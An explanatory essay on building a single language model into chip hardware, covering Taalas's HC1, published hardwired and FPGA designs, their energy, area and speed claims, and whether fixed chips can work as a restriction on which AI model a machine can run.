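# Building a single program into hardware as a limit on what a machine can run

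## What it means to build one program into a chip

Most computers hold the program they are running in memory, and anyone who can write to that memory can change the program. Engineers can instead build a calculation into a circuit by arranging transistors and wires so that numbers go in and the answer comes out. The finished chip does only that calculation for as long as it works. In February 2026 Taalas, a Toronto company, presented a chip built this way to run a language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text. The chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, it cannot run any other model.

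A chip that can run only one model matters for AI safety because nobody can use it to run a more dangerous one. A government or company might therefore treat the hardware as a restriction. How well the restriction would work depends on what the manufacturer has fixed, because "it can run only one program" can mean more than one thing.

### One calculation in three forms

A general-purpose processor, such as the CPU in a laptop or the GPUs that run most AI, computes y = 3x + 2 by following a short list of instructions in memory: fetch x, multiply it by 3, add 2 and store the result as y. Each instruction is a number. A small store called the program counter holds the memory address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it (the number switches on the right part of the arithmetic circuit), carries it out and moves the counter forward. Nothing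 in the circuit is specific to 3 or 2. Both are in memory with the instructions, so a programmer can compute 5x + 2 by replacing the 3 with a 5. Engineers devised this arrangement, called the stored program, in the 1940s to replace a much slower way of programming. Operators of the ENIAC, an early American computer, programmed it with switches and patch cables, and setting up and debugging one program could take three weeks.

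The same calculation, 3x + 2, can be done with fixed gates, each made of a few transistors that combine binary signals into a new one. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. A circuit can do this without gates by running the wire for each digit to the next place. Since 3x = 2x + x, one adder makes 3x from x and its shifted copy, and a second adder adds the 2. If x is 5 (101 in binary), the shifted copy is 1010, the sum is 1111 (15), and adding 10 (2) gives 10001 (17). The circuit has no program counter and fetches no instructions. The 3 exists only in where some of the wires go. For 5x + 2, those wires would have to run two places over instead of one, because 5x = 4x + x. The owner of a finished chip cannot move them and would need a new chip. Engineers call such a chip an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), meaning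 that it is designed for one use and cannot be changed after manufacture.

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit can be configured after manufacture. It contains thousands of small lookup tables, each of which can act as any logic gate with a few inputs, and a mesh of wires connected by switches. A configuration file, the bitstream, fills in the tables and sets the switches. Once it has loaded, x passes through two adders without any instructions, just as in the fixed chip. But the description of those adders is stored in writable memory, so an engineer can make the same chip compute 5x + 2 by preparing and loading another bitstream.

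Building a program into a circuit makes each multiplication smaller but requires many more multipliers. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li 2025), which describes a simulated design for a chip with a language model in its wiring, gives the example of multiplying by 0.375. A multiplier that accepts any two numbers takes about 250 gates, while two shifts and one adder take 16. But a processor can use one multiplier repeatedly, whereas a circuit of this kind needs separate hardware for every multiplication in the program. Li prepared a small neural network with 16,384 multiplications for an FPGA, once with its constants in memory and once with every multiplication wired separately. The first version took 11,309 lookup tables, or 21% of the chip. That is only enough for about 500 ordinary multipliers, so the design must have used each one many times. The second needed 170,502 tables, more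 than three times what the chip had, even though the fixed multipliers in a companion test were smaller than ordinary ones (12.3 tables each against 22.3).

### Printing the circuit

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon, with transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above, joined by vertical connections. The factory projects each layer's pattern onto the disc from a separate plate called a photomask. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, count about 70 masks for a chip at 5 nanometres, a recent generation of manufacturing. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, which does not pass through an ordinary mask, so the factory uses reflective masks that cost five to eight times as much. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full set of masks costs around $30 million.

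A company uses the same masks to print every chip, so it spends almost all of that money before the first sale. The money is part of non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost, which covers everything a company spends on design and masks before it has a chip to sell. How much this cost matters depends on how many chips the company makes. Li estimates $2–3 million for an older, 28-nanometre process, or about $250 a chip over a run of 10,000 and $2.50 over a run of a million.

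Changing the program means paying for new masks, though not necessarily for all of them. Liu and colleagues laid out, but did not manufacture, a set of sixteen chips for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion constants. Sixteen full mask sets would cost $480 million. By putting everything specific to the model into a few upper layers of metal, they let all sixteen chips share 60 of the 70 masks, which reduced their estimate to $65 million, with about $37 million in masks for each later update. The design depends on each constant having only four bits, and so only sixteen possible values. The chip has one region of circuitry for each value, and each input is wired to the region that matches its constant. If inputs a and b both need multiplying by 3, they go to the same region, and the chip computes 3(a + b) instead of 3a + 3b. The transistors underneath are the same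 for every model. Taalas similarly changes two layers of metal for a new model, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Customers can have working cards in two months, but the cards already in use can't be changed.

HC1 keeps its constants in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the chip's layout. It is usually a grid with a transistor at every crossing, where a connected transistor stands for 1 and an unconnected one for 0. It has no circuitry for writing, so no command can change a bit. It also takes up less space than SRAM, the writable memory found on most processor chips. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another design on paper, reports that a bit of ROM needs one transistor and about a third of the area of a bit of SRAM, which commonly needs six transistors.

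### The parts of a language model

A language model is a calculation like 3x + 2, but with billions of constants rather than just the 3 and the 2. Training sets these constants, which are called weights, and running the finished model is called inference. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The model passes these through a stack of layers that multiply by weights and add, and the last layer gives a score for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights do not change during inference, so a designer can consider building them into the metal of a chip.

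The text does change, and the model has to keep a record of it. In every layer, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache to reuse whenever it produces a later token. According to *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores keys and values for all of it, then adds one entry per layer for each token it writes.

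How much of the work involves this record? Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, give a formula for the number of multiplications per token:

N = P + 2 × layers × heads × width × L

P is the number of weights, and L is the length of the text so far in tokens. "Heads" are the parallel units in each layer that compare the current token with earlier ones, and the width is the length of the lists each head handles. The factor of 2 appears because the model multiplies once against the keys and once against the values. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, P is 1.72 billion. With 28 layers, 16 heads, a width of 128 and a text of about 16,000 tokens, the other term comes to 1.88 billion. At that length, more than half of the multiplications use keys and values, which do not exist until the model is given a text. A mask cannot hold them, so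 any machine that runs a language model of this type must have writable memory.

Adapters are another reason to include some. Retraining every weight of a model for a new task takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction, called an adapter. Where the model computed Wx, with W a large table of weights, it now computes Wx + B(Ax). The table A reduces x to a short list of, for instance, 16 numbers, and B expands that list to full length again. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights, while A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Even a small adapter can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues added adapters amounting to 0.22% of the weights to a model of about 7 billion. Its share of exactly right answers on SQuAD, a reading test, was still low but rose from 3.8% to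 12.1% without any change to the original weights.

### Degrees of fixedness

Between a processor that runs anything and a circuit that computes 3x + 2, designers have several places to stop.

| Degree | What the factory fixes | What someone can still write | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program | The instructions the processor understands | Programs, weights, all data | A GPU |
| Fixed architecture, loadable weights | The order and size of the model's operations | Weights, KV cache | The design of Manohararajah and Thangarasa |
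| Fixed weights, some writable memory | Architecture and original weights | Adapters, KV cache | HC1; the design of Wang and colleagues |
| Everything fixed | The whole calculation | Nothing; inputs only pass through | A circuit for 3x + 2 |

For its owner, an FPGA belongs in the top row with the GPU, because loading a new bitstream turns it into a different circuit, within the limits of its size.

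Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose chip does not yet exist in silicon, point out that when a chip fixes only the architecture, a new task requires a training run but not a new chip. For one architecture, they trained separate sets of weights to draft text for a larger model, screen prompts for safety, operate software tools and reason about finance. Liu and colleagues describe Sohu, a chip from the company Etched, as another that fixes the architecture but not the weights.

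Once the weights are fixed, what can still change on the chip depends on how much writable memory remains and what it is for. Wang and colleagues provide 1.86 gigabytes of ROM for the model and 288 megabytes of SRAM for adapters and the KV cache. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes that HC1 supports LoRA adapters and lets users set how much text the model takes into account. Liu and colleagues leave adapters to future work, but they keep one part of the model, the embedding tables that turn tokens into numbers, in ordinary writable memory.

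Li's chip, which has no memory and belongs in the bottom row, is only an apparent exception because it cannot produce text alone. A conventional processor next to it holds the KV cache, compares each token with the earlier ones and picks the next token. Since a completely fixed chip can be part of a machine that is not fixed, a description of how fixed something is needs to specify whether it refers to the chip, the card or the computer.

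### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that a machine can run only one program can mean three things: nobody can load another program into it, nobody can alter the program it has, or the machine can do only a limited set of things. All three are true of the circuit for 3x + 2, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other machines some can be true while others are false.

HC1 cannot accept a second model, so the claim about loading holds for it. The claim about altering holds only for the original weights. An adapter leaves those weights in place but changes the sum that the chip computes, and therefore its answers, whether we call this altering the program or supplying it with data.

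Li models his chip on the video game cartridges of the 1980s. Players could not rewrite the ROM in a cartridge, but the console ran whichever cartridge they plugged in. The HC1 is somewhat similar in that it comes on a card for a standard server slot, and an owner who wants to run a different model can buy a GPU and plug that in.

The claim that the chip can do only a limited set of things does not follow from the other two. An ordinary processor is also a fixed circuit. Its gates carry out one procedure (fetch the next instruction, do it, move on) that nobody can replace or edit, yet it can run every program because programs reach it as data. Alan Turing described the general case in 1936: one unchanging machine that reads a description of any other machine and does what that machine would do. How much a fixed circuit can do therefore depends on what its one program does with its input.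 A circuit that computes 3x + 2 can do very little, but one that runs a language model can do a great deal. Liu and colleagues defend the expense of wiring in a language model on the ground that a single model can serve a wide variety of tasks. A regulator who wants to keep a more dangerous model off a chip needs assurance that no other model can be loaded. To rule out harmful uses of the model already on it, the regulator would need assurance that the chip can do only a limited set of things, which fixed wiring does not provide.

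## The case for building an AI model into silicon

Engineers who design single-model chips mostly want to save time and energy, and in exchange they accept that each chip can run only one model. A model's weights stop changing once training ends, and a company may then run the model for months and for millions of people. An ordinary chip still keeps the weights in memory, like any other data, and fetches them again for every token it generates.

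### The cost of fetching constants

Li works out what this costs for a model with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits. Moving one bit from a laptop's memory to its processor takes about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the fetching for one token costs

112 × 10⁹ bits × 20 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 2.24 joules

before the processor has multiplied anything. For an answer of 400 tokens, the machine fetches the same 14 gigabytes 400 times and uses about 900 joules.

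Fetching also takes time. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, enough to read this model's 14 gigabytes about 240 times. For a single user, it therefore cannot generate more than about 240 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

Li then breaks down the energy used by one multiplication. A GPU with 8-bit weights uses 160 picojoules to fetch the weight from memory, 40 to move it across the chip and 1 for the arithmetic. A chip with the weights in its wiring would use no energy for the fetch, 4 picojoules in its own wires and 0.05 for the arithmetic. The totals are 201 and 4.05 picojoules, a ratio of almost 50. Li obtained these figures from a software model and from published energy figures for an older Nvidia GPU, so they are simulated, not measured.

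The ratio of 50 also assumes that the GPU has only one user. All users of a model need the same weights, so an operator can fetch each weight once and apply it to many conversations. If 32 conversations share a fetch, the energy used per conversation falls from 160 picojoules to 5, and the ratio falls to about 11 with Li's other figures unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that chances to reuse a weight are disappearing, because a language model does only about one operation with each weight it fetches when it writes a token. This is true of a single conversation, but a GPU running 32 conversations together can use each fetched weight for all of them. Much of the disagreement about how far fixed chips are ahead is therefore about whether the GPU is serving one conversation or many.

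Fixing the weights also leaves some of the work unchanged. In Li's design, the processor that handles the KV cache would limit the whole system to 10–20 tokens a second on a standard laptop, and the system would draw 7–12 watts. Li calls this 10 to 15 times as efficient as a GPU that draws 200–300 watts. But the GPU may also generate more tokens, so a fair comparison needs the energy per token. Li's system would use between 0.35 and 1.2 joules per token, while a GPU that uses 201 picojoules per weight would use 1.4 joules for a model with 7 billion weights. On these numbers, the complete machine saves between a seventh and three-quarters of the energy, which is useful but far less than a 50-fold reduction. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about fixed digital chips in general, noting that read-only weights do not reduce the work of moving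 the KV cache and comparing tokens with one another.

Groq and Cerebras shorten the distance that weights travel by loading them into SRAM on the chip itself, where they can still be rewritten. Liu and colleagues cite reports that such chips are up to 20 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. But they object that reading a weight from SRAM still typically takes several times as much energy as calculating with it. Writable memory also takes up more room than ROM. According to Wright and colleagues, a writable cell can be more than ten times the size of a read-only one in chips that calculate inside their memory. Larger cells require longer wires, which slow the chip and waste energy.

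### Multiplying by a number that never changes

A fixed weight also makes the arithmetic simpler. As in the circuit for 3x + 2, a chip can multiply by a constant by shifting the digits of x, which takes only wires, and adding the shifted copies. Computing 7x as 4x + 2x + x takes two adders, but computing it as 8x − x takes only one subtraction. If x is 5 (101 in binary), 8x is 101000, and subtracting 101 leaves 100011, or 35. This method uses canonical signed digit form, in which each digit of a number can be 1, 0 or −1. Li cites earlier work in which this form reduced the number of adders by 30–40% on average.

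Very coarse weights leave hardly any multiplication to do. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 7, for example, multiplying by 0 takes no hardware, multiplying by 1, 2 or 4 takes only wires, and multiplying by 3, 5, 6 or 7 takes a single adder or subtractor. Li also rounds the smallest weights down to zero, which removes their circuits, and expects this to apply to 15–25% of the weights in a typical model.

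Li estimates that an ordinary unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, takes 1,180 gates, and that a unit with a fixed weight takes 243, which would be a reduction of 4.85 times. However, Li elsewhere puts an ordinary 8-bit multiplier at 200–300 gates. If it takes 250, and the parts that add and hold the total take 87 as they do in the fixed unit, the ordinary unit has 337 gates and the reduction is 1.4 times. In the FPGA test, fixed multipliers took a little over half as many lookup tables as ordinary ones, which is also a much smaller reduction than 4.85 times.

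Even the smaller units would need far too much silicon for a large model. Liu and colleagues allow about 200 transistors for each weight, including those that do the adding, and 138 million transistors per square millimetre in a 5-nanometre process. They calculate that the 120 billion weights of GPT-oss 120B would take up 176,000 square millimetres, more than 200 chips of the largest size a factory can print. Each chip would need its own masks because it would hold different weights.

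### Adding first and multiplying once

Their answer is the grouping of inputs that share a weight, which they call Metal-Embedding. Suppose that one unit of a network has the weights 2, 3, 2 and 3 and receives the inputs 1, 4, 5 and 2. Taken in order, the calculation needs four multiplications:

2×1 + 3×4 + 2×5 + 3×2 = 2 + 12 + 10 + 6 = 30

The first and third inputs share the weight 2, and the other two share the weight 3. So the chip can add within each pair and then multiply:

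2(1 + 5) + 3(4 + 2) = 12 + 18 = 30

Now there are two multiplications, and there would still be two with a thousand inputs, as long as every weight was a 2 or a 3. In GPT-oss 120B, a unit has 2,880 inputs but only 16 possible weights, so it needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

The chip also simplifies the adding. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so the circuit can count the ones in each place, which takes much less hardware than adding thousands of whole numbers. In the region of the chip that handles the weight 2, the inputs are 1 (001) and 5 (101). The count is two in the ones place, none in the twos place and one in the fours place, and 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×4 = 6, the same as 1 + 5.

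Liu and colleagues laid out a block of 131,072 four-bit weights in three ways. With a separate circuit for each weight, the block took 14.3 times the area of an SRAM that could hold the same weights. With Metal-Embedding, it took 0.95 times the area. The Metal-Embedding circuit was slightly smaller than the SRAM even though it does the whole calculation, while an ordinary design would need arithmetic circuits in addition to the SRAM.

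The method depends on weights having few possible values. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 values, many more than a unit has inputs, so inputs would rarely share a weight and there would be little to group.

The design must also handle units that use the 16 weight values in different proportions. One unit might have 400 inputs with a certain weight and another only 50, yet the transistors underneath must be identical if all the chips are to share masks. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the counters into slices that take 32 inputs each, and the upper wiring joins as many slices as each value needs. Every unit has 106 slices, with room for 3,392 inputs. That is 512 more than it needs, equal to one slice for each of the 16 values, so the inputs fit even if the last slice for every value is almost empty.

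### What the layout and simulation support

The complete design for GPT-oss 120B has 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each, or 13,232 square millimetres in all. The weights are in four of the upper metal layers, M8 to M11. The layout passed the standard software checks on spacing and connections and met its timing target at 1 gigahertz. Nobody has made the chips, and Liu and colleagues leave some manufacturing problems to future work, such as variation between transistors and spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

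Their simulation gives a speed of 249,960 tokens a second. They compare this with 45 for a single H100, on which they ran the same model, and with 2,940 for Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, which they measured through the company's public cloud service. They base their claim of a speed 5,555 times that of a GPU on the H100 comparison.

This overstates the gain. The design uses sixteen chips and the comparison is with a single H100. Per square millimetre of silicon, the ratio is about 340. The 249,960 tokens a second is also a total across all conversations. Each of the model's 36 layers has its own hardware, divided into six stages, and each stage can work on a different conversation. The system can therefore handle 216 conversations at once, at about 1,160 tokens a second each. The Cerebras figure of 2,940 was measured through a public service, so it is probably the speed that one customer gets.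 If so, the fixed design would be slower than Cerebras for any single user. Its advantage would be in the number of users it can serve, which can't be compared using the Cerebras figure.

The H100 figure of 45 tokens a second is hard to explain. At four bits each, GPT-oss's 120 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 56 times a second. But GPT-oss is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to blocks called experts, and each token uses only four of the 128 experts in each layer. Even when serving a single conversation, the card has to read only a small part of the weights for each token, so it should manage far more than 45 tokens a second. Liu and colleagues write that they tuned each system for its best throughput, but they don't report how many conversations the H100 was serving. That makes it harder to judge how much of the ratio comes from the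 wiring and how much from a weak baseline.

The simulated power figures are more informative because they show where the energy goes once the weights no longer move. The wired weights fill 69% of each chip but use only 25% of its power, partly because so few experts are active at a time. The on-chip memory for the KV cache, the links between chips and the connection to outside memory together use 64%. Liu and colleagues' layout is therefore consistent with Wright and colleagues' argument that, after the weights, the next large use of energy is moving data that can't be wired in.

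### The chip that Taalas built

HC1 is the only one of these designs that has been manufactured. On its product page, Taalas calls it a "technology demonstrator" and lists 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in a 6-nanometre process. An H100 is almost exactly the same size but can run any model that fits in its memory.

Taalas puts the speed at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with a prompt and an answer of 1,000 tokens each. Bajic writes that the chip is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative and uses a tenth of the power. The company measured its own chip and Nvidia's B200, and took the speeds of Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services.

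There seems to be no independent laboratory test of the speed, but people have tried the public chatbot that Taalas put online. In CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026), the reviewer got about 20,000 tokens a second for "what is 2+2?" and 15,000 to 16,000 for more typical questions. A request for a 100-page book produced an outline of 14 chapters in 0.064 seconds. These figures are consistent with the company's claim, but they come from the chatbot's own counter, which has not been independently checked. The demo is still clearly much faster than an ordinary service. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, decided not to post a video of it because the response appeared so quickly that the video would have looked like a screenshot.

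The claim is also physically plausible. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second from memory, so with 8 billion weights of one byte each, it could write at most 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. ITdaily's headline, *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*, gives the ratio between the two chips. Dividing 17,000 by 28 puts the B200 at about 600 tokens a second, which is reasonable for a card with that limit. A chip that never fetches its weights has no such limit. As with Li's estimate, though, comparing speed per user favours fixed hardware most, because a B200 can serve many users each time it reads the weights.

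### What coarse weights cost in quality

Taalas fitted the model on one chip partly by storing some of its weights in 3 bits and the rest in 6. A 3-bit weight can have only eight values. Meta released the model with 16-bit weights, so Taalas had to round each of the 8 billion weights to the nearest available value. Bajic concedes that this makes the model's answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU, but gives no figures. He says that the industry had not settled on a standard for such low-precision numbers when Taalas began the design, and that the next generation of chips, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

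Outside users have not measured how the chip's altered weights affect its answers. The CNX Software reviewer warns that the answers "are not always correct" but attributes this to the model's small size, which would cause mistakes on any hardware. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give the same questions to HC1 and to a GPU running the original weights. Without such a test, Meta's published benchmark results for Llama 3.1 8B do not strictly apply to the chip, because its weights differ from the originals.

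Li's design has the same uncertainty. Li cites studies in which 4-bit and even 3-bit weights reduced accuracy by less than 1%, but has not tested the proposed chip's weights on any standard benchmark. Li later relies on accuracy results for 8-bit weights, which would need twice the storage of the 4-bit weights used to calculate the chip's area.

### The second model

HC1 is a weak test of Taalas's claim that it can put a new model into hardware in two months, because that figure is for putting another model on an existing chip design. HC1 appeared in February 2026, 19 months after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Willison supposed from this gap that the company needs a long time to produce a new model, but Taalas also had to design the whole chip in that time.

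Taalas planned a second model, which would be a better test. It would be a medium-sized model, built on the HC1 design, that reasons step by step before it answers. In February 2026, Bajic expected it to reach the company's laboratory in spring and its online service soon afterwards. CNX Software reported that it would launch in the second quarter of the year. Taalas planned to follow it with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, on HC2, and to put that into use in winter.

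There is no sign that either had shipped by the middle of November. The Russian article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), on the chip company AMD's completed purchase of Taalas, describes HC1 as the first such processor and mentions no other. It still attributes the speed of 17,000 tokens a second to Taalas's own measurements, and reports that AMD has not announced which of its products will use the technology or when they will go on sale. Taalas may have had the second model working in its laboratory without announcing it, but its claim of two months per model is still unconfirmed nine months after the company made it.

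### How much silicon a model needs

A chip's area limits how large a model it can hold, so it matters whether the published areas are believable. Dividing each area by the number of weights in the model makes the figures easier to compare.

| Design | Process | Weights | Total area | Area per billion weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 6 nm | 8 billion | 815 mm² | 102 mm² | Manufactured; area as stated by Taalas |
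| Liu and colleagues, Metal-Embedding | 5 nm | 120 billion | 13,232 mm² | 110 mm² | Layout only |
| Liu and colleagues, a circuit for each weight | 5 nm | 120 billion | 176,000 mm² | 1,467 mm² | Estimate |
| Li, as stated | 28 nm | 1.1 billion | 520 mm² | 473 mm² | Estimate |
| Li, by Li's own formula | 28 nm | 1.1 billion | 850 mm² | 773 mm² | Estimate |

In the first two rows, two groups used different methods and similar manufacturing processes, and both needed a little over 100 square millimetres per billion weights. One of these chips has been built, which makes the other layout more credible. HC1 has only about 6.6 transistors per weight, including those used for everything else on the chip, so Taalas cannot be giving every weight its own 200-transistor multiplier and must have found a way to share or shrink the arithmetic.

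Li's figures have a more serious problem. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, Li assumes 4 bits per weight and 0.12 square micrometres per bit, which gives 528 square millimetres for storage. Li multiplies this by 1.4 for the wiring between the parts and by 1.15 for control circuits to get 850. In the next line, Li gives the final area as 520 and explains the difference only with the words "optimized synthesis". This final area is smaller than the 528 square millimetres calculated for storage alone.

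For the model of 7 billion weights, the formula gives 5,410 square millimetres, but Li again uses a smaller figure, 3,680. Li's cautious estimate, in which the wiring multiplies the area by 3 instead of 1.4, is 7,885 square millimetres. This matches the result of scaling up 3,680, whereas putting 3 into the original formula gives about 11,600. At 460 square millimetres per chip, the model would then need 26 chips instead of the 18 that Li allows for.

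A larger problem is that the formula gives each weight the space of four bits of read-only memory (ROM), or 0.48 square micrometres, while the rest of the paper describes a chip in which every weight has its own circuit of 243 gates. To fit, each gate would have to be about a sixtieth of the size of one bit of ROM. This is impossible, because a bit of ROM needs only one transistor and a gate needs several. Liu and colleagues' estimate for a circuit of this kind also suggests that Li's areas are too small. At their rate, 1.1 billion weights would take about 1,600 square millimetres even at 5 nanometres, where transistors are far smaller than at 28. Li's areas might suit a chip that stores its weights in ROM and reads them out to a smaller number of shared multipliers, but that chip would not have the savings in gates and energy that Li claims.

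The table can also be used to estimate how many chips a larger model would need. At HC1's density, DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, would need 84. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that Taalas has already run it on 30, at 12,000 tokens a second for each user. That would mean about 22 billion weights on each chip, nearly three times as many as HC1 holds. At the time, Taalas had presented only one product, the Llama chip, and Bajic was promising higher density and a frontier model for HC2, which did not yet exist. The 12,000 tokens a second can therefore only be a projection for future hardware, although the article presents it as a result already achieved.

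### Letting the material do the calculation

All of these chips are digital, which means they represent numbers as ones and zeros and use transistors to add them up. Wright and colleagues propose to go further and shape a piece of material so that its ordinary physical behaviour carries out the calculation. They call such a device a physical foundation model, after "foundation model", the term for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

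The main example is a long, thin block of glass. A device turns the input numbers into a pattern of light and sends it in at one end. Tiny variations inside the glass bend and scatter the light, so each point at the far end receives a mixture of light from many points at the near end. These variations determine how much each input contributes, so they act as the weights in a weighted sum. HC1 carries out the same operation with transistors, but in the glass the light does all the sums in a single pass. Detectors at the far end turn the result back into digital numbers.

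A stack of layers that only compute weighted sums is equivalent to one such layer, so a neural network also needs a step between layers whose output is not proportional to its input. Wright and colleagues would use short, intense pulses of light for this step, because very bright light changes how glass bends it.

They assume that each weight takes up a cube one wavelength of light on each side, which is about a micrometre inside the glass. A trillion weights would then fit into about a cubic centimetre, which they picture as a rod one millimetre across and a metre long. One pass of the light would use around 100 microjoules and take 100 nanoseconds, compared with the 1 joule and 25 milliseconds they assume for a digital machine. The energy figure is generous to the digital machine, because it allows 1 picojoule per operation, while Li estimates 201 for a GPU with one user.

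The gap in energy use would grow with the size of the model. Most of the energy for the glass rod goes into making the light bright enough, which depends on the rod's width, not its length. With a thousand times as many weights, the rod would be ten times as wide in each direction and ten times as long. Wright and colleagues estimate that it would use ten times as much energy as before, while the digital machine would use a thousand times as much.

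They describe these devices as "purely hypothetical" and their figures as physics calculations, not engineering designs. They estimated the energy needed to get numbers into and out of the light without designing the equipment, and warn that these estimates may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. They also assume that the glass loses very little light, which is harder to achieve in a longer rod. Similar calculations for electronic versions depended heavily on the assumptions. For a grid of fixed resistors, the energy could grow in proportion to the number of inputs or to its fourth power, and they thought the fourth power more likely for large grids. They left the electronic results out of their comparison.

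The strongest part of the proposal is that fixing the weights allows many more pixels. The best programmable devices for shaping light have around 10 million. A factory could print more than a trillion fixed pixels, each 250 nanometres wide, on a single 300-millimetre wafer, and even on equal areas the fixed version would have at least 100 times as many. But the rod could not replace a whole computer. Wright and colleagues expect that in most cases programmable processors would have to prepare its input and adapt its output to particular tasks, and perhaps correct for differences between the trained model and the version the factory made in glass.

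## The case for FPGAs and other reprogrammable hardware

A chip with a model built into its wiring becomes obsolete when its owner wants a different model. Li assumes that a fixed chip would stay in use for one or two years, but admits that models change faster than that. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 three months after Llama 3. Li therefore recommends fixed chips for models that a company plans to support for a long time, and advises against them for research models that change every month or models adapted to one person. Manohararajah and Thangarasa consider fixed chips a poor choice even for small models with narrow jobs, because the models change every few months even when the jobs stay the same.

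An FPGA can be configured as a circuit for one job and reconfigured later for another. This flexibility makes it larger, slower and less power-efficient than a fixed chip built for the same job. A language model's weights are far too large to fit in an FPGA's logic, so engineers who run language models on FPGAs keep the weights in memory, much as a GPU does.

### Inside an FPGA

The lookup tables in an FPGA are tiny memories. A table with three inputs holds eight bits, one for each combination of inputs, and the inputs are the address of the bit it outputs. Two such tables can add one place of two binary numbers. Both take as inputs the two digits in that place and the carry from the place to the right.

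| Inputs | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table: digit of the sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second table: carry to the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bitstream writes these rows into the two tables. A different row of eight bits would make the same table an AND gate, an OR gate or any other of the 256 possible functions of three inputs. Many FPGAs have six-input tables, which hold 64 bits each. A flip-flop next to each table stores the output until the next tick of the chip's clock, so a long calculation can proceed in steps.

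A grid of wires connects the tables, with switches where the wires meet. Each switch is a transistor, held open or closed by one bit of the configuration memory. To turn 3x + 2 into 5x + 2, an engineer can leave the adders' tables unchanged and change which switches are closed.

Tables are a bulky way to multiply or to store data, so manufacturers also build multipliers and blocks of memory into the chip. The bitstream sets what these connect to but cannot change their design. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compares ASICs with the Stratix II, an FPGA whose smallest multipliers take nine-bit numbers. Four of them together can multiply 18-bit numbers, and eight can multiply 36-bit numbers.

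An engineer describes the circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software generates the bitstream from that description. The software translates the description into tables, chooses a position for each one and routes the wires between them. It starts from a random arrangement, so the speed of the finished circuit depends partly on chance. Kuon and Rose ran the software five times for every circuit and kept the fastest result.

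Most FPGAs hold their configuration in SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The chip must therefore reload its configuration file, called a bitstream, at every start, usually from a separate memory chip. It remains one particular circuit until the next load, when anyone who can supply a bitstream the chip accepts can turn it into a different one.

Loading a bitstream is quick, but designing the circuit can take months. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) assumes, based on advice from industry, that writing a new application takes between two weeks and two and a half months, converting it into a form the chip can load takes up to another month and a half, and testing takes up to a month and a half more. These ranges also cover programs for CPUs and GPUs. The total is between one and five and a half months, which is not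 obviously shorter than the two months Taalas claims for putting a new model into metal. The advantage of FPGAs is that their owners can use the new design on chips they already have.

### What the flexibility costs

Kuon and Rose implemented a set of test circuits twice, once on the Stratix II FPGA and once as ASICs built from standard gates. Both versions used 90-nanometre processes, so the differences come from the kind of chip, not its age. The table shows how many times larger and slower the FPGA versions were on average, and how many times more power they used.

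| Parts of the FPGA that the circuit used | Area | Delay | Power while switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
| These and multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| These and memory blocks | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| These, multipliers and memory blocks | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

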